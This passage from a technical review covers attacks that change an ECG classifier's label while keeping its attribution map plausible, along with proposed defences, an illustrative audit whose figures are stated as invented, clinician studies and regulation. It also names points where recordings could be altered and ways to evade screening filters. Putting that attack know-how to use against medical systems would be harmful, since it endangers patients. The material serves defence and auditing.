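Because of the minus sign, training rewards a large distance between the two maps, so the explainer learns to produce a visibly different map for an attacked image.

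This defence was tested by retraining the RTS explainer. Random noise was added to the test images at two levels, which made the classifier mislabel 3 percent and 30 percent of them. On the mislabelled images, the retrained explainer's maps changed much more than the ordinary explainer's. ADV² could no longer keep the map close to the original when run against the retrained explainer. Retraining left the maps of unaltered images almost the same.

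Of the defences for explanations discussed here, this is the only one designed for the heartbeat case, since it makes the map change when the label does. The evidence is limited, because it covers only one explainer and the test used the same attack as the training. An attacker with a different method might find inputs to which the explainer has not learned to react. The retrained explainer may also have learned to detect traces of ADV², in which case a changed map would be a useful warning but would not show what the classifier relied on.

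TimeX and TimeX++ also train a mask generator, so engineers could adapt the method to them. But training that rewards any change in the map would push it away from the correct location when the evidence for the old and new labels is in the same part of the signal, as it is for the two bundle branch blocks.

### Making maps steadier

Most of the other proposals train for the opposite result, an explanation map that stays the same when the input changes slightly. They follow from the curvature bound on gradient maps.

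Dombrowski and colleagues reduced curvature in three ways in their 2020 paper. They kept the network's weights small, they replaced ReLU units with softplus, and they added the squared norm of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing that norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every input value, or 10,200 passes for a single activity recording. They estimated it from random directions instead:

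$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|Hv\|^2\big], \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The vector $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along $v$. Its squared length, averaged over random directions $v$, equals the squared norm of $H$. Computing $Hv$ for each direction takes little more computation than an ordinary training step.

They tested the combination on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured the correlation between maps before and after a change to the image. The combination raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. The change was random noise, although the paper calls the altered images "adversarially perturbed". An attacker who searched for the worst change would move the maps further, and these figures don't measure how much further.

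*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes ATEX, a training scheme that needs no second derivatives. ATEX takes the gradient at a training image, generates new points by moving away from the image at right angles to the gradient, and trains the network to give the same output at all of these points. If the output doesn't change in these directions, the gradient has to keep pointing the same way.

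Tang and colleagues used optimised attacks that changed the explanation map but preserved the prediction. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.69 with ATEX at the largest budget and 0.54 for a network with only softplus units. On handwritten digits, the figures were 0.78 and 0.71.

Their description of the ideal result shows why this doesn't help with wrong labels. A model with a perfectly stable explanation near an input could have the form

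$$f(x) = \sigma(\phi^\top x)$$

where $\phi$ is the explanation and $\sigma$ is a function that always increases. Such a model behaves like the linear classifier with the constant map: the label can flip while the relative importance of the values stays the same.

Tang and colleagues also prove that the gradient map lies along the same line as a simple one-step attack on the label. ATEX therefore does not protect against changes in that direction. They argue that if an attacker can change the output in only one direction, adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels, has fewer directions to defend. They report that it needed fewer attacked examples on networks trained with ATEX. Steady maps and robust labels may therefore work well together, but the label still needs separate protection.

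The most recent of these proposals, by Mehrpanah and colleagues, raises the learning rate (the size of each training step) until training is almost unstable, rather than adding a loss term. Large steps tend to move the network out of narrow valleys in the loss and into flatter regions, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. Under assumptions that include smooth losses and training close to convergence, they show that this flatness also extends to changes in the input.

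Sensitivity was measured as the largest change in a map's direction that an attack could find, with a penalty whenever the attack changed the classifier's output. It ranges from 0, when the direction stays the same, to about 2. The photographs came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
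|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

If we ignore the penalty, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to turning the map by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The large learning rate reduced sensitivity about as well as the explicit curvature penalty, which made training roughly four times slower. In the last row, ResNet50's maps were perfectly stable but the network was guessing among ten classes, so a defence should not be judged by stability alone.

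To extend these gains to attention maps, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the usual attention with a version whose weights need not add up to one. The result depended heavily on the function they used, and the change rules out starting from an existing trained network.

Since the attack in these tests tried to leave the output alone, the table can't show whether a wrong label became harder to obtain.

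### Protecting the label

If no perturbation within the attack budget can change a classifier's predicted label, every dual-target attack with that budget fails, whichever explainer is used. ECG researchers have worked on such classifiers for years, usually without considering explanations.

Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, combine several networks and use their disagreement as a warning. The average of the networks' probabilities gives the label. The uncertainty score is the entropy of that average minus the average entropy of the $K$ individual outputs:

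$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

If one network gives "normal" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69, each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.33, and the score is about 0.37. If both networks give 0.9, the score is zero.

Networks trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so one attack can make them all give the same wrong answer. Wiedeman and Wang try to prevent this in two ways. Decorrelation penalises a network during training if its internal features can be predicted from those of another. Frequency partitioning filters the signal so that different networks receive different frequency bands. The table gives results for single-channel recordings with four possible labels, under PGD attacks that targeted all the networks together. The attack strengths are on a scale specific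 to this data set. The last column is the share of wrong answers that the ensemble marked as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, strength 10 | Accuracy, strength 50 | Accuracy, strength 100 | Wrong answers marked uncertain, strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 9.6% | 22.8% |
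| Adversarial training and decorrelation | 80.1% | 76.8% | 58.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Decorrelation and frequency bands | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 68.3% |

Adversarial training protects labels best, and its results are the easiest to translate into a limit on dual-target attacks. Under a PGD attack of strength 50, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 53.3 percent, so at least 36 percent of the correctly labelled recordings were misclassified. A dual-target attack of that strength would change no more labels than the strongest attack on the label alone, but PGD provides only an estimate of that limit.

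Decorrelation with frequency bands provides useful warnings but does almost nothing to keep the label correct. On unaltered recordings, it balanced correct answers against warnings about as well as the ordinary ensemble did. The 68.3 percent is an average over thresholds, not a detection rate, and some of those thresholds are so strict that the ensemble would also send many correct answers for review. An attacker who knows about the uncertainty score can target it too, by trying to make all the networks agree on a wrong label.

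Longer signals with more channels are harder to protect. On recordings with 12 channels and nine labels, adversarial training cut accuracy on unaltered signals from 80.3 to 58.4 percent, a loss few hospitals would accept for the gain under attack. At the second of four attack strengths, adversarial training gave 21.8 percent accuracy, compared with 13.5 percent for the ordinary ensemble.

Much better figures for the same 12-channel collection appear in Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*. Their network suppresses internal channels that attacks tend to activate, uses a form of adversarial training, and ends in an unusual set of units. Each unit computes

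$$u(x, w, b) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b$$

which is the largest gap between any feature and its stored weight, plus a constant. With features (1, 4), weights (0, 1) and no constant, the gaps are 1 and 3 and the output is 3. If no feature moves by more than 0.1, the output can't move by more than 0.1 either. Two class scores that lie more than 0.2 apart therefore can't change places.

That guarantee applies only from the features onward. An ordinary convolutional network computes the features from the signal and can turn a small change in the heartbeat into a large change in the features, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker's changes to the signal.

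Chen and colleagues report robust accuracies under PGD of 91.0 percent on the MIT-BIH heartbeats, the source of the ECG data in the dual-target study, and 83.0 percent on the 12-channel recordings. Each figure is the accuracy on unaltered signals multiplied by the average accuracy over a range of attack budgets. For example, 98 percent on unaltered beats and an average of 93 percent under attack would give a score of about 91 percent. Accuracy at the largest budget could be well below that average.

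It is hard to explain the contrast with Wiedeman and Wang's 21.8 percent from the study designs alone. Chen and colleagues left out recordings with several labels, used eight of the 12 channels and repeated examples from rare classes, and the two scales of attack strength may differ. Their attack may also have been less effective, because a unit that responds only to the largest gap has a gradient for one feature at a time, which gives PGD little guidance. Wiedeman and Wang note that early defences that obscured the gradient stopped weak attackers but failed against sophisticated ones. Before relying on the 83 percent, an auditor should repeat the test with an attack that doesn't depend on this network's gradients, such as one built on a different network.

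A hospital could also screen the signals instead of changing the classifier. PGD tends to leave small square steps on an ECG trace that no heart produces, and a filter could look for them. But attackers can smooth their changes with almost no loss of effectiveness. At strength 50, the ordinary ensemble classified 2.8 percent of recordings correctly under PGD and 3.3 percent under a smoothed attack. An autoencoder missed most BlackTreeS signals and might miss TSEF too, because both attacks leave much of the signal unchanged.

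### A sample audit

Wang and colleagues call for "coupling-aware" evaluation, which tests the classifier and the explainer as one system, but they don't give a procedure. At a minimum, an audit would have to count both outcomes on the same signals, use attackers who know about every safeguard, and check whether the maps that survive are faithful. The example below applies these requirements to an imaginary heartbeat system, and all its figures are invented.

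| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A classifier with three labels and TimeX++; software compares each map with the patient's earlier one and raises an alarm if they differ too much |
| Threat model | The attacker can alter a recording before it reaches the classifier, and knows the classifier, the explainer and the alarm completely |
| Budget | 5 percent of each channel's own range; cardiologists relabelled 100 altered beats and disagreed with the original label on 2 |
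| Signals | 1,000 beats that the classifier labelled correctly |
| Alarm setting | Goes off on 5 percent of beats with ordinary sensor noise |
| Attack on the label alone | 700 beats receive the chosen label, and 250 of these pass the alarm |
| Adaptive dual-target attack | 620 beats receive the chosen label, and 410 of these pass the alarm |
| Joint success rate | 41 percent |
| Faithfulness test on the 410 | Restoring the highlighted stretch brings back the old label for 300 beats; restoring a random stretch of equal length does so for 60 |

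An auditor who tried only the first attack would report that a quarter of the beats can have their labels changed without triggering the alarm. The adaptive attack changes fewer labels, but more of the changed beats evade the alarm. An attacker could also try both attacks on each beat and keep whichever worked, which would raise the rate to between 41 and 66 percent. Even that would be a minimum, because a stronger attack might exist, so a result of 2 percent would have shown only that these attacks rarely worked.

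The noise setting matters because an alarm that always goes off would catch every attack. The cardiologists' relabelling guards against counting a changed label as an error when the altered beat does look like the new class.

The faithfulness test shows what needs repair, which for the 300 beats is the classifier. For the other 110, the changes elsewhere were enough to keep the wrong label, and the map directed the reader away from those changes. The explanations for these beats come closest to fabricated reasons. An auditor can run this test because they made the alterations and still have the originals. A hospital with one suspicious recording has no original, so it must use a deletion test, whose results are uncertain.

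The report should also break down the results by label pair. A high joint rate for two labels that share a location, such as the bundle branch blocks, would mean that the map is the wrong thing to monitor.

### What an outside auditor can check

The sample audit assumes that the auditor can run the whole system. But a regulator or a patient's lawyer may receive only the explanations that the system's owner chooses to share. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how much an outsider can establish in such cases. They considered decisions about people, such as loans, and explanations that state what would have led to a different outcome.

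In one of their examples, a lender rejects an application from a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Several sets of changes would have led to approval. In one, she earns €28,000 and is a man. In another, she earns €26,000, has a permanent job and is 31. If the lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it reports the first, which has two changes rather than three and exposes the discrimination. But after seeing the possible explanations, the lender can instead announce that it ranks them by distance on a common scale. The distances are then 1.04 and 1.02, so it reports the second. Both rules are respectable, and an auditor who checks the lender's arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

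Hinns and colleagues compared auditors who had full access to the explanation procedure, partial access to it, or access only to the explanations. Detection was very limited in practice, and selective explanations could be hard to recognise even with full access. Selection often changed scores on standard quality measures by less than those scores ordinarily vary between valid explanations. The researchers recommend that auditors rely less on detecting selection afterwards and more on setting the procedure in advance, so that others can reproduce it.

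Attribution maps for signals give an owner similar freedom to choose a favourable explanation. Integrated Gradients depends on the choice of baseline, and TimeX depends on a preset mask rate and a random initialisation. An owner could try several settings and report the one whose maps look best to a cardiologist. Requiring the owner to register these settings before the audit would remove most of that freedom.

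Registering the explanation procedure would not protect against a doctored heartbeat recording, because an auditor who reruns the procedure on that recording will reproduce the same wrong label and the same reassuring map.

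## Evidence from medical and industrial use

A manipulated attribution map does harm only if it affects what someone does. Hospitals already use ECG classifiers, but the map is rarely the first thing a doctor sees. PMcardio, a commercial system that looks for heart attacks, shows an alert with a button that opens a heat map (Powerful Medical, *ECGxplain™*). *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes other products that send an alert to a smartphone or put a probability in the patient's record.

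### What clinicians do with the map

The label itself affects care. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, describe the EAGLE trial, which gave some primary care clinicians a classifier's results for low ejection fraction. In this condition, the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Clinicians who received the results diagnosed more cases within 90 days than the others and ordered more ultrasound scans for patients with a positive result.

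There is much less evidence about maps. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz report that clinicians find them "somewhat helpful", but mostly as reassurance and seldom as a reason to change a patient's management. A small study, *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024), uses the same phrase. Three clinicians looked at 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain and judged whether a coronary artery was blocked. They then saw the classifier's map for each ECG. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the maps' helpfulness at 0.66 on average and their confidence in the classifier's predictions at 1.71.

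The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether a map would change treatment decisions. It also had no comparison group without maps, so the clinicians' confidence may not have come from the maps. The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised two of the 12 leads even when the obvious changes were in others, but they remained fairly confident in the predictions. This suggests that an attacker might not need a convincing map to get such readers to accept a changed prediction.

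*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from interviews with 23 British clinicians. Most said they wouldn't need to know how an algorithm reached its decision if it was accurate enough. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because the department was already overwhelmed. But the clinicians liked seeing the relevant part of the trace in colour, and one said that highlighting "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". A dual-target attack would exploit this reaction, though interviews record what people expect to do rather than what they do.

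Developers sometimes treat such a reaction as a success. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in the model, and the paper counts this as strong validation. More trust is an improvement only if trust rises more for correct predictions than for wrong ones, and a survey about example reports can't establish that.

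Vadillo and colleagues expected a real expert to notice a wrong label. That is reasonable for a bundle branch block, which a cardiologist can see on the trace, but newer classifiers detect conditions that nobody can reliably read from an ECG. Shaulian and colleagues give low ejection fraction as an example. For such a label, the doctor has only the classifier's output and perhaps an explanation map. An attack that hides disease would be harder to catch than one that causes a false alarm, because a false alarm would usually lead to an ultrasound scan that corrects it, while a false "normal" leads to no further test.

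*Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining* (2022) describes work at a telemedicine provider on a system that flags low-quality medical exams and explains the problem to technicians. A technician could rely directly on the highlighted stretch to decide what to fix before recording again, so a misleading saliency map could lead to a second low-quality exam.

### When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

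*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest controlled experiment on signals. In it, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations that the readers believed came from the AI, and deliberately made 40 percent of them wrong or not quite relevant. One group of readers gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other saw the AI's from the start.

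| Group | Readers | Accuracy without help | With the AI's diagnosis | With its explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own diagnosis first | Novices | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| Own diagnosis first | Experts | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| AI's diagnosis first | Novices | – | 83% | 82% |
| AI's diagnosis first | Experts | – | 82% | 82% |

Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they changed how readers responded to advice. In the group that diagnosed before seeing the AI's advice, an explanation made readers who had been right significantly more likely to switch to the AI's wrong answer. It also made readers who had been wrong more likely to accept a correct answer.

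An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose a reader disagrees with the AI on 40 cases, and the AI is right on 25 of them and wrong on 15. Without explanations, the reader switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the 25 cases where it is right and 3 of the 15 where it is wrong, a net gain of 7 correct answers. With explanations, the reader switches in 14 of the 25 and 7 of the 15. The net gain is still 7, so average accuracy is unchanged, but the reader has accepted more than twice as many errors. This increase matters for manipulation because an attacker ensures that the classifier is wrong on the chosen recording.

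The experiment has two limitations here. The readers saw the explanation after the AI's diagnosis, which gave them another chance to change their minds, and some might have done so even without an explanation. The explanations were also written text rather than attribution maps.

Cabitza and colleagues did use maps in a second experiment, in which 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans. Each radiologist diagnosed half of the scans before seeing the AI's advice and the other half after seeing it. When they diagnosed first, adding a Grad-CAM map to the advice lowered accuracy from 84 to 73 percent for the less experienced and from 85 to 80 percent for the more experienced. The drop in accuracy wasn't statistically significant with so few radiologists, but they did follow wrong advice significantly more often. When the AI's advice came first, the maps made little difference.

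*Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports that among 44 cardiology residents and specialists, trust in the AI, a high opinion of its explanations and willingness to defer to it were positively correlated, though the correlations can't show which came first.

Other studies found a weaker effect or the opposite one. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors were not significantly more likely to follow advice with an explanation than advice alone, possibly because the advice alone had already persuaded nearly everyone it could. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations made users think longer when they disagreed with the model, which may protect them from relying on it too much.

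A wrong label can also mislead people without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The account mentions no explanations, so the suggested category was apparently enough. An attacker gains little by preserving the map when people defer this much. Preserving it matters more when readers would otherwise hesitate, or when auditors or software check the map itself.

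*From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) calls for randomised studies that compare clinicians who see only an ECG classifier's predictions with clinicians who also see explanations, and count how often each group overrides an error. A test of manipulation would also need to compare wrong labels with scattered maps against wrong labels with preserved maps. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians saw identical explanations whether the AI's advice for a patient was safe or dangerous, which unintentionally came close to the second condition. The dangerous advice was deliberately extreme, but an attacker could choose a subtler error.

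Explanations that make people compare alternatives may offer some protection. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports mixed results for attribution maps but better results for similar past cases and for arguments for and against a diagnosis. The supporting experiments had only 16 and 10 participants. If an attack altered a normal heartbeat recording, similar past cases might help if the software selected them by the shape of the trace, since most would probably still be normal. If it selected them by the classifier's internal features, the attack could also distort the selection.

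### How often researchers check explanations

Many researchers publish explanations without assessing them. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, found that 43 percent of the studies they reviewed did not assess their explanations. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a survey of work on tabular and time series data, found several papers that applied explainers without assessing the explanations.

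Researchers who assess a map often check whether it makes medical sense. For example, *ECG-XPLAIM* (Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo et al., 2025) examined Grad-CAM maps for correctly and incorrectly classified ECGs and reported that they highlighted physiologically relevant segments. This is a sensible way to look for obvious faults, such as a classifier that relies on noise between beats, but it measures plausibility, which a dual-target attack is designed to preserve.

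Reviews of medical imaging suggest that the habit extends beyond ECGs. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* covers 193 studies, of which 104 relied mainly on expert feedback and only 10 on numerical measures. Most of those measures assessed the predictions instead of the explanations. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, 33 of 61 studies reported no formal clinician review of the explanations. Eight used numerical evaluations, but none met the review's definition of a faithfulness test.

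### Who could alter a recording

The dual-target attacks in the laboratory set individual values of a signal precisely. A patient can distort a recording by moving or shifting an electrode, but can't control the distortion precisely enough to produce a particular label and map. An attacker would need access to the recording after the electrodes pick it up and before the classifier processes it.

The products that Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe have several points where an attacker could alter the data before it is classified. Viz.ai's software takes raw ECGs from the hospital's ECG management system, so someone who could edit records there could change the classifier's input. Eko Health's digital stethoscope sends its recordings to a mobile device by Bluetooth, so they could be altered on the wireless link or on the device. PMcardio can work from a photograph of a printed ECG. An attacker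 could alter the photograph, but converting it back into a signal would probably blur very fine changes.

Processing may also weaken an attack designed for the raw signal. ECG software commonly filters out slow drift and fast noise and converts recordings to a standard sampling rate, for example from 360 to 250 values per second. An attacker who knows these steps can account for them when calculating changes to the signal, and one who can edit the signal after processing can ignore them. The most likely attacker is therefore an insider or someone who has broken into the hospital's or manufacturer's systems. Such a person might find it easier to change the stored diagnosis directly, unless the hospital protects its reports better than its recordings.

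Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn that tiny alterations can cause serious errors in deployed systems, but they don't report an incident. The countermeasures they suggest include encrypting the signal during classification and training models without pooling patients' data. These protect privacy but wouldn't stop a recording that someone had altered before encryption.

A real attack would be hard to recognise. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite one study in which conventional software misread 39 percent of ECGs and another in which it was wrong about a major type of heart attack in 26.5 percent of cases. Several of the British clinicians said they had learned to ignore automated readings. One more wrong label would hardly prompt an investigation, and anyone who opened a reassuring map would have less reason to investigate. If the attacker had overwritten the stored recording, investigators would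 also have no original to compare it with.

A maintenance engineer may depend more than a doctor on the location that a map marks. If a classifier reports a boiler fault and the map highlights one sensor, the engineer may open the machine there, so a misleading map could send the engineer to the wrong part even when the fault is real. Inspection would expose many false alarms, as an ultrasound scan does in medicine, but a fault the classifier missed would prompt no inspection. This comparison is an inference from how the two jobs work, and the user studies above can't confirm it because they included only medical staff.

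### What regulators ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates ECG classifiers as medical devices in the United States, and the Medical Device Regulation applies in Europe. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz say that meeting these requirements increasingly takes evidence from prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, as well as monitoring after release and human oversight. Most of this evidence concerns whether the predictions help patients, so an attribution map can't replace it. In *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026) caution that explainability does not guarantee clinical safety and that attribution maps are sensitive to small disturbances in the signal.

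Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires protection against inputs designed to make a model err. This covers a heartbeat recording altered to get the wrong label, but the article does not separately require the explanation to withstand manipulation. These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices.

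Software updates make it harder to detect attacks by monitoring attribution maps. Since December 2024, final FDA guidance has let manufacturers make changes that the agency approved in advance without filing a new application for each one. But retraining can change the maps even if the predicted label stays the same. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on ECG classifiers in *Signal or noise?* and found that maps from differently initialised versions of a network had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65, depending on the method. After an update that retrains the network, a hospital would have to collect new reference maps before it could use a drift alarm to tell an attack from the effects of the new software.
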